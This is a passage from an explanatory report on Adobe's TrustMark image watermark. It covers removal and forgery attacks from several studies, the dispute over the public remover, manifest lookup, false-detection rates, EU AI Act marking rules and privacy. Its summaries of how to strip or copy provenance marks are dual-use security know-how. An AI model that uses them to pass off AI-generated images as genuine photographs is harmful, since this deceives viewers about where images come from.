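Bui and colleagues also ran a gradient attack on TrustMark. An attacker who has the extractor's weights can calculate how each pixel affects the output, then change the pixels in small steps until the extractor fails. They limited the change to 8 grey levels out of 255. When TrustMark had been trained without simulated damage, the attack removed the mark from every picture in fewer than 50 steps. When it had been trained with severe simulated damage, the mark survived more than 3,000 steps in 32% of the pictures.

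Training against damage therefore makes this attack slower, but the other 68% of pictures still lost their watermarks within 3,000 steps. The test counted the attack as a success only when bit accuracy fell to about 51.6%. The default error correction can repair only five wrong bits, so a real lookup would usually fail long before that.

Adobe now publishes the weights, so anyone can meet the attack's main requirement. The attack is also probably fast. Reading a watermark takes 25 milliseconds on the consumer graphics card used in the 2023 paper, so even 3,000 steps would probably take only minutes. The result is best read as a comparison between two ways of training TrustMark. It gives little reason to think that the public version's watermark can survive an attack by someone who has downloaded the model.

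The question matters little in practice, because the remover takes out the watermark in one pass and damages the image much less. In a direct comparison on variant B, the gradient attack reduced bit accuracy to 62.9% with a PSNR of 23.5 dB, while the remover reduced it to 55.3% with a PSNR of 48.5 dB. The comparison favors the remover, since the gradient attack doesn't try to restore the original image.

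### Attackers without the model

An attacker may not need the model to remove the watermark. In *What Breaks Local Watermarks?*, Yao, Poór and colleagues (2026) tested five watermarks, including TrustMark, each confined to part of a picture. They applied 55 transformations, none designed to defeat a particular watermark, and every watermark failed on some of them. Geometric changes and generative AI edits could destroy the payload completely, and an AI edit could do so even when it did not overlap the marked area. They point out that any ordinary edit that destroys a watermark is also a removal attack that requires no knowledge of the watermark. A slight rotation appears to be such an attack on TrustMark, though software that straightened the picture first might recover the mark.

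*Transferable Black-Box One-Shot Forging of Watermarks via Image Preference Models* (Souček, Rebuffi and colleagues, 2025) reports tests of deliberate attacks that leave the picture's composition unchanged. The paper's own method, which needs only one marked picture and no access to the watermark's software, reduced TrustMark's bit accuracy to 60%. PSNR averaged 31.2 dB across the four watermarks attacked, a typical error of about 7 grey levels. Two methods that regenerate the picture with a diffusion model, the type of AI behind many image generators, reduced TrustMark's bit accuracy to 56%, but PSNR was only about 25 dB and the pictures contained invented details. Passing the picture through a neural compression model left every bit intact.

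In *DEMARK*, Song, Xing and colleagues (2026) assumed that the attacker could neither see the model nor query a detector. They attacked 2,000 marked pictures from each of two datasets, which reduced TrustMark's bit accuracy to 67.8% on one and 57.6% on the other. An existing attack based on a diffusion model reduced it to 58.3% and 62.4%. Neural compression left 82–85% of the bits correct, whereas Souček and colleagues found that the watermark survived a different compression model perfectly.

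Song and colleagues also report how often a detector could still recognise the mark after their attack while wrongly flagging no more than one in a thousand unmarked pictures. The rate for TrustMark was 67.9% on one dataset and 57.7% on the other, higher than for any of the five comparable watermarks. These rates deserve some caution because they are almost identical to TrustMark's bit accuracies, which is not the case for the other watermarks. Even if the rates are correct, detecting a mark is easier than reading it, and average bit accuracies this low mean that most identifiers are lost.

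TrustMark shares this weakness with its rivals. Kazempourradi and colleagues cite a proof by Zhao and colleagues that adding noise to a picture and then reconstructing it can remove invisible pixel-level watermarks in general.

### The dispute over releasing the remover

Adobe distributes the remover with its Python software, and Bui and colleagues have added it to the Rust version. Someone passing off an AI-generated image as a photograph could use it to erase the link to a record showing that the image is AI-generated. Attacks that don't use the remover also work, but they damage the picture more and take more skill.

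The Content Authenticity Initiative replies that Content Credentials are opt-in and exist so that honest creators can vouch for their work. People can already strip metadata and use other methods to remove invisible watermarks, so releasing the code does not change the threat. A missing credential does not directly indicate whether a picture can be trusted. Besides re-marking, the remover can legitimately be used to redact an identifier.

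The outside studies support the claim that attackers could remove the watermark without the released remover, but not that the release changes nothing, since convenience and image quality also matter to an attacker. Withholding the remover might not have helped for long, because anyone can use the public embedder to produce any number of matching marked and unmarked pictures, the same kind of data Bui and colleagues used to train their remover.

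The Content Authenticity Initiative acknowledges an exception to the argument about missing marks. If a publisher usually marks its pictures, the absence of a mark may imply something, so an attacker could strip the mark from a news agency's genuine photograph to make it look unofficial.

The opt-in argument also applies better to photographers than to AI companies. The EU's AI Act requires providers of generative AI to mark their output in machine-readable form, and since 2 December 2026 this has applied even to systems already on the market before August. The marking must be as robust as is technically feasible, but the Act sets no threshold. It is unclear how well a provider would meet that standard by relying only on a watermark that has a free public remover.

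## Release, use and the risk of a wrong match

The remover is part of a free package whose MIT licence covers the trained models as well as the code, which is not true of every research watermark. Kazempourradi and colleagues checked the licences of code and models separately, and left Microsoft's InvisMark out of their ranking because its model files had no stated licence. TrustMark's released models were trained on licensed Adobe Stock images, which may also reassure companies that worry about copyright in training data.

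Bui and colleagues maintain three versions of the software:

| | Python | Rust | JavaScript |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes watermarks | Yes | Yes | No |
| Reads watermarks | All variants | All variants | Q and P as supplied |
| Removes watermarks | Yes | Since version 0.5.0 | No |

The Python version can also store short text, up to eight characters in the default mode, whereas the Rust version accepts only strings of bits. The Content Authenticity Initiative's *TrustMark JavaScript example* is a starting point for browser extensions and reads watermarks on the viewer's machine.

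### From identifier to record

Suppose the news agency registered its photograph with Adobe, and a reader finds a copy that has lost its manifest. Under Adobe's *CAI Soft binding resolution API*, the reader's software can recover the manifest in three steps:

1. Read the identifier from the picture. Adobe's example uses variant P in BCH_4 mode, which gives 68 bits.
2. Send the identifier to Adobe's matching service, which returns the IDs of any manifests registered under it.
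3. Use each ID to download the manifest from Adobe's cloud.

In the example, the software also uploads the picture, names Adobe's fingerprint algorithm and supplies the watermark as a "hint". The service could therefore compare the picture with the record. But the similarity score in the example response is empty, so developers can't assume that the service made this comparison.

The lookup works only if somebody has kept a copy of the manifest, as the Content Authenticity Initiative's *Using TrustMark with C2PA* points out. Here Adobe keeps the copy, but the agency could run its own database. The watermark holds a random identifier but not the database's address, so the reader's software must already have that address. Some entries in C2PA's public list of soft-binding algorithms include the address of a lookup service, but those for TrustMark variants Q, C and P do not. If the agency closed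 its database, software could still read the watermark but could no longer use it to retrieve the manifest.

Separate databases could also give the same identifier to different pictures. Among a billion random 61-bit identifiers, the chance that at least two are the same is about 20%. With 68 bits it falls to about 0.2%. A single database can check for duplicates before issuing an identifier, but separate databases would have to coordinate to do this.

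### Who uses it

C2PA's specification recommends that soft bindings use an algorithm from its list. TrustMark variants Q and C joined the list in May 2024, and P in February 2025. By 16 September 2026, the list had 53 entries, with 44 watermarks and 9 fingerprints. C2PA sets no performance threshold, and a listing does not mean that anyone uses the algorithm. The entry for one audio watermark describes its service as a demo that signs manifests with test certificates.

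The clearest example of the watermark in use is Adobe Content Authenticity, a free app that entered public beta in 2025. It attaches Content Credentials to a creator's files and watermarks images with TrustMark's variant P. According to Adobe, it also stores a fingerprint and a small thumbnail in the company's public cloud. A Chrome extension can read the watermark on websites that do not support Content Credentials.

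Other developers have reused the code. *TrustMark.js* is an independent JavaScript version, and *Source code for wibench.algorithms.trustmark.wrapper* shows that the Russian research institute ISP RAS has built TrustMark into its watermark-testing toolkit. These projects are evidence that the software is easy to adopt, but they don't put watermarked pictures into circulation.

Adobe does not appear to have published the number of images watermarked with TrustMark or the number of lookups. Collomosse and Parsons mention many millions of Firefly images a day, but that is the number Adobe fingerprints, so it does not measure TrustMark's use.

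### Signposts to other watermarks

A browser would need dozens of decoders, many of them proprietary, to read every watermark on C2PA's list. A signpost watermark avoids this by indicating which decoder to use. The image carries one watermark that holds the identifier and a second, a TrustMark, that holds the first watermark's number on C2PA's list. Number 1, for example, is Digimarc's watermark. The Content Authenticity Initiative recommends BCH_SUPER for signposts because the short message leaves plenty of room for error correction.

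Adobe and Digimarc showed in 2025 that two competing watermarking systems can work together. The Content Authenticity Initiative's *Digital watermarking for interoperable and durable Content Credentials* describes a browser extension that finds the TrustMark with open-source code, loads the right company's decoder and fetches the record from that company. Adobe and Digimarc tested this with their Chrome extensions, but the announcement gives no recovery rates.

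Two watermarks in one picture can interfere with each other, and the one added first usually suffers. *Signpost Watermarking* (Agarwal, Asnani and Collomosse, 2026) measured this effect on TrustMark-P. On undamaged pictures, TrustMark-P kept 98.4% of its bits after PixelSeal was added and 99.4% after InvisMark, and BCH_SUPER could easily correct the errors in both cases. After MaskWM it kept 93.2%, an average of about seven wrong bits, which is close to the eight that BCH_SUPER can correct. These results broadly support the claim that TrustMark coexists with most other watermarks.

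An older signpost called ZOETROPE reduced TrustMark-P far more, from 99.6% to 72.3%. Agarwal and colleagues therefore trained a new 32-bit signpost to coexist with other watermarks. During training, the software adds the signpost to a picture, puts another watermark on top, and penalises the networks if they can no longer read the signpost. It does this with four watermarks, including TrustMark-P, whose own networks stay fixed.

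TrustMark-P kept 98.8% of its bits under the new signpost. The extra training also made the signpost easier to read. With TrustMark-P added on top, the signpost's bit accuracy on damaged copies was 96.0%, whereas without the training, the overlay reduced it from 95.7% to 84.1%.

Even at 96% bit accuracy, all 32 bits would be correct in only about 27% of pictures if errors were independent. But a number from the current list needs just six bits, which leaves 26 for error correction. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that a standards body agree on a common format. The new signpost is still a research proposal, separate from the TrustMark signpost in the 2025 demonstration.

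### What EU law requires

Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires AI companies to mark synthetic audio, images, video and text so that they can be detected as artificially generated or manipulated. The marking methods must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable, as far as is technically feasible. The Act does not specify a technique, so it neither requires nor approves TrustMark.

TrustMark meets only part of this requirement by itself. Its identifier is machine-readable, but the statement that an image is AI-generated is in the manifest. A provider that relied on TrustMark would also need to keep the manifest available and make sure other people's software could find it.

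### Watermarks in unmarked pictures

TrustMark's decoder sometimes reports a watermark in a picture that has none. Kazempourradi and colleagues decoded each of their 85 unmarked pictures four times: untouched, compressed, reduced to half size and cropped. Variant P's decoder reported a valid watermark at least once for 5 pictures (5.9%), Q's for 8, B's for 10 and C's for 13 (15.3%). The false-positive rates per decode were 2.1% to 4.4%.

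The cause is the error correction. The extractor returns 100 bits for any picture, and for an unmarked one they are close to random. The decoder then checks whether the 96 payload and parity bits are within t flips of a valid string, where t is the number of flips it can correct. If the payload has k bits, there are 2^k valid strings, and each has Σ C(96,i) strings within reach, counting i from 0 to t. No string is within reach of two valid ones, so the chance that the decoder accepts a random string is

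P(accept) = 2^k × Σ C(96,i) / 2^96 = Σ C(96,i) / 2^(7t)

The second step follows because the other 96 − k bits are parity bits, seven for each correctable flip. In BCH_3, each valid string has 1 + 96 + 4,560 + 142,880 = 147,537 strings within three flips of it, including itself. Dividing this by 2²¹, or 2,097,152, gives 7.0%.

| Mode | Chance of accepting random bits | Chance of reaching one of a billion records |
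|---|---|---|
| BCH_3 | 7.0% | 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ |
| BCH_4 | 1.3% | 4 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
| BCH_5 | 0.19% | 8 × 10⁻¹³ |
| BCH_SUPER | 0.0002% | 2 × 10⁻⁹ |

The overall chance that random bits pass depends on how many modes the decoder tries. The Rust decoder by Bui and colleagues can fall back on all four, which makes the chance about 8.4%. Their documentation describes the Python decoder as using the version bits to select the mode and mentions no fallback. If the Python decoder tried only the selected mode, random bits would pass 2.1% of the time on average, since random version bits would select each of the four modes equally often.

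The benchmark's rates are closer to the 2.1%. They also varied with the type of picture. The decoder found a watermark in as many as 3 of the 8 high-dynamic-range panoramas, though 8 is a very small sample. The JavaScript example runs the extractors for both Q and P, which should roughly double the risk.

A service that issues only BCH_5 identifiers can reduce false detections by ignoring the other modes. With the Rust decoder, this would cut the chance of a false detection from 8.4% to 0.19%.

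A false detection very rarely leads to somebody else's record, because the decoded identifier is effectively random and almost certainly not in the database. The last column of the table gives the chance of such a match for a database of a billion records, all in the same mode. Usually the lookup finds nothing, but the software has still made an unnecessary query, which in Adobe's example means uploading the picture. Displaying a provenance label as soon as the decoder reports a watermark, before any record has arrived, would be a more serious mistake.

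Kazempourradi and colleagues recommend an expected-payload test, which the agency could use to check whether a picture on a website is a copy of one particular photograph. The agency already knows which 100 bits to expect, so its software can skip error correction and count how many match. The test requires at least 74 matches, and random bits would have about an 8 in 10 million chance of reaching that threshold.

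None of the 85 unmarked pictures passed, but that sample is far too small to confirm such a low false-positive rate. The rate is based on the assumption that unmarked pictures yield random bits. The test tolerates 26 wrong bits, while BCH_5 can repair only five, so the test can recognise copies too damaged for an ordinary lookup.

But the test doesn't help a reader who doesn't know where a picture came from. Trying every identifier in a database of a million would produce 0.8 false matches on average. The reader's software also can't decode an identifier, look it up and use it as the expected payload, because that would compare the watermark with itself.

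### Copied and forged watermarks

Deliberate copying is a much greater risk than a chance match. Anyone could use the public software to copy an identifier into a fake, as in the example of the storefront and the riot. The Content Authenticity Initiative recommends checking the picture against the retrieved record, and notes that a person can compare it with the thumbnail commonly included in a manifest instead of using a fingerprint.

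Souček and colleagues found TrustMark very difficult to forge from an image alone. Their method estimates the watermark in one marked picture and adds it to another. The decoder then read 61% of TrustMark's bits correctly, compared with 83% for Video Seal and 100% for CIN, an older watermark. They suggest that TrustMark resists copying because both its embedder and its extractor depend heavily on the picture. With 39 wrong bits, the forged identifier would be unreadable in any of TrustMark's modes.

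This result does not apply to an attacker who has the embedder and the extractor, and Adobe gives both away.

The evidence on attackers without the software is also mixed. In *TetherMark*, Wei, Li and colleagues (2026) copied watermarks between photographs of different products in the same category, such as two wristwatches. TrustMark-P's check accepted 80% of 240 copies made with the method from Souček and colleagues, and 91% of those made with another method, WMCopier. These rates are hard to reconcile with a bit accuracy of 61%. Wei and colleagues chose their own acceptance threshold for each watermark and used different pictures, which may explain some of the gap.

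The watermark tests did not compare the picture with a stored record, so they do not measure how often a full Content Credentials check would fail. The research team's own system, TetherMark, adds a secret test of whether the picture shows the registered object, and it accepted only 9% and 16% of the copies. It needs a private key and about 600 kB of private data per picture, which makes it a poor fit for a watermark that anyone should be able to check.

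Similar products are also hard to tell apart by fingerprint. In the tests by Kazempourradi and colleagues, near-copies in a product catalogue caused most of the false matches. Photos of a storefront and a riot should have clearly different fingerprints, but photos of two watches of the same model may be wrongly matched. A person looking at a small thumbnail could make the same mistake.

Comparing the picture with the record also fails to catch a thief who replaces the watermark in the agency's photograph and registers the photograph under their own manifest. The fingerprint would match because the thief computed it from the same picture. The viewer would have to notice that the signature is not the agency's.

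### A persistent identifier

If the watermark survives when a platform strips the metadata, it still links the image to its manifest, a link the photographer may have wanted to remove. If the manifest includes a name or a camera's serial number, anyone who can look up the watermark's identifier can find that information. Even without a lookup, the shared identifier reveals a connection between two accounts that post copies of the same marked file.

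The Content Authenticity Initiative replies that TrustMark does not track users, because it stores only a generic identifier for looking up provenance information. The Initiative also rejects the concern that people could use TrustMark to mark images secretly, arguing that anyone can build a detector or remove the watermark.

The reply fairly describes the recommended use. A random identifier reveals nothing about a person by itself, and using a new one for each export would make separate exports harder to link. But the software does not enforce this practice, so a developer could write a username or customer number into the payload, or watermark a user's pictures without asking. The public decoder and remover help only people who suspect a watermark is there.

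The lookup raises a separate privacy issue because the database operator learns which record the reader requested. In Adobe's example, the operator also receives the picture. Privacy therefore depends largely on what the manifest contains, who can retrieve it, and what the operator does with the queries.
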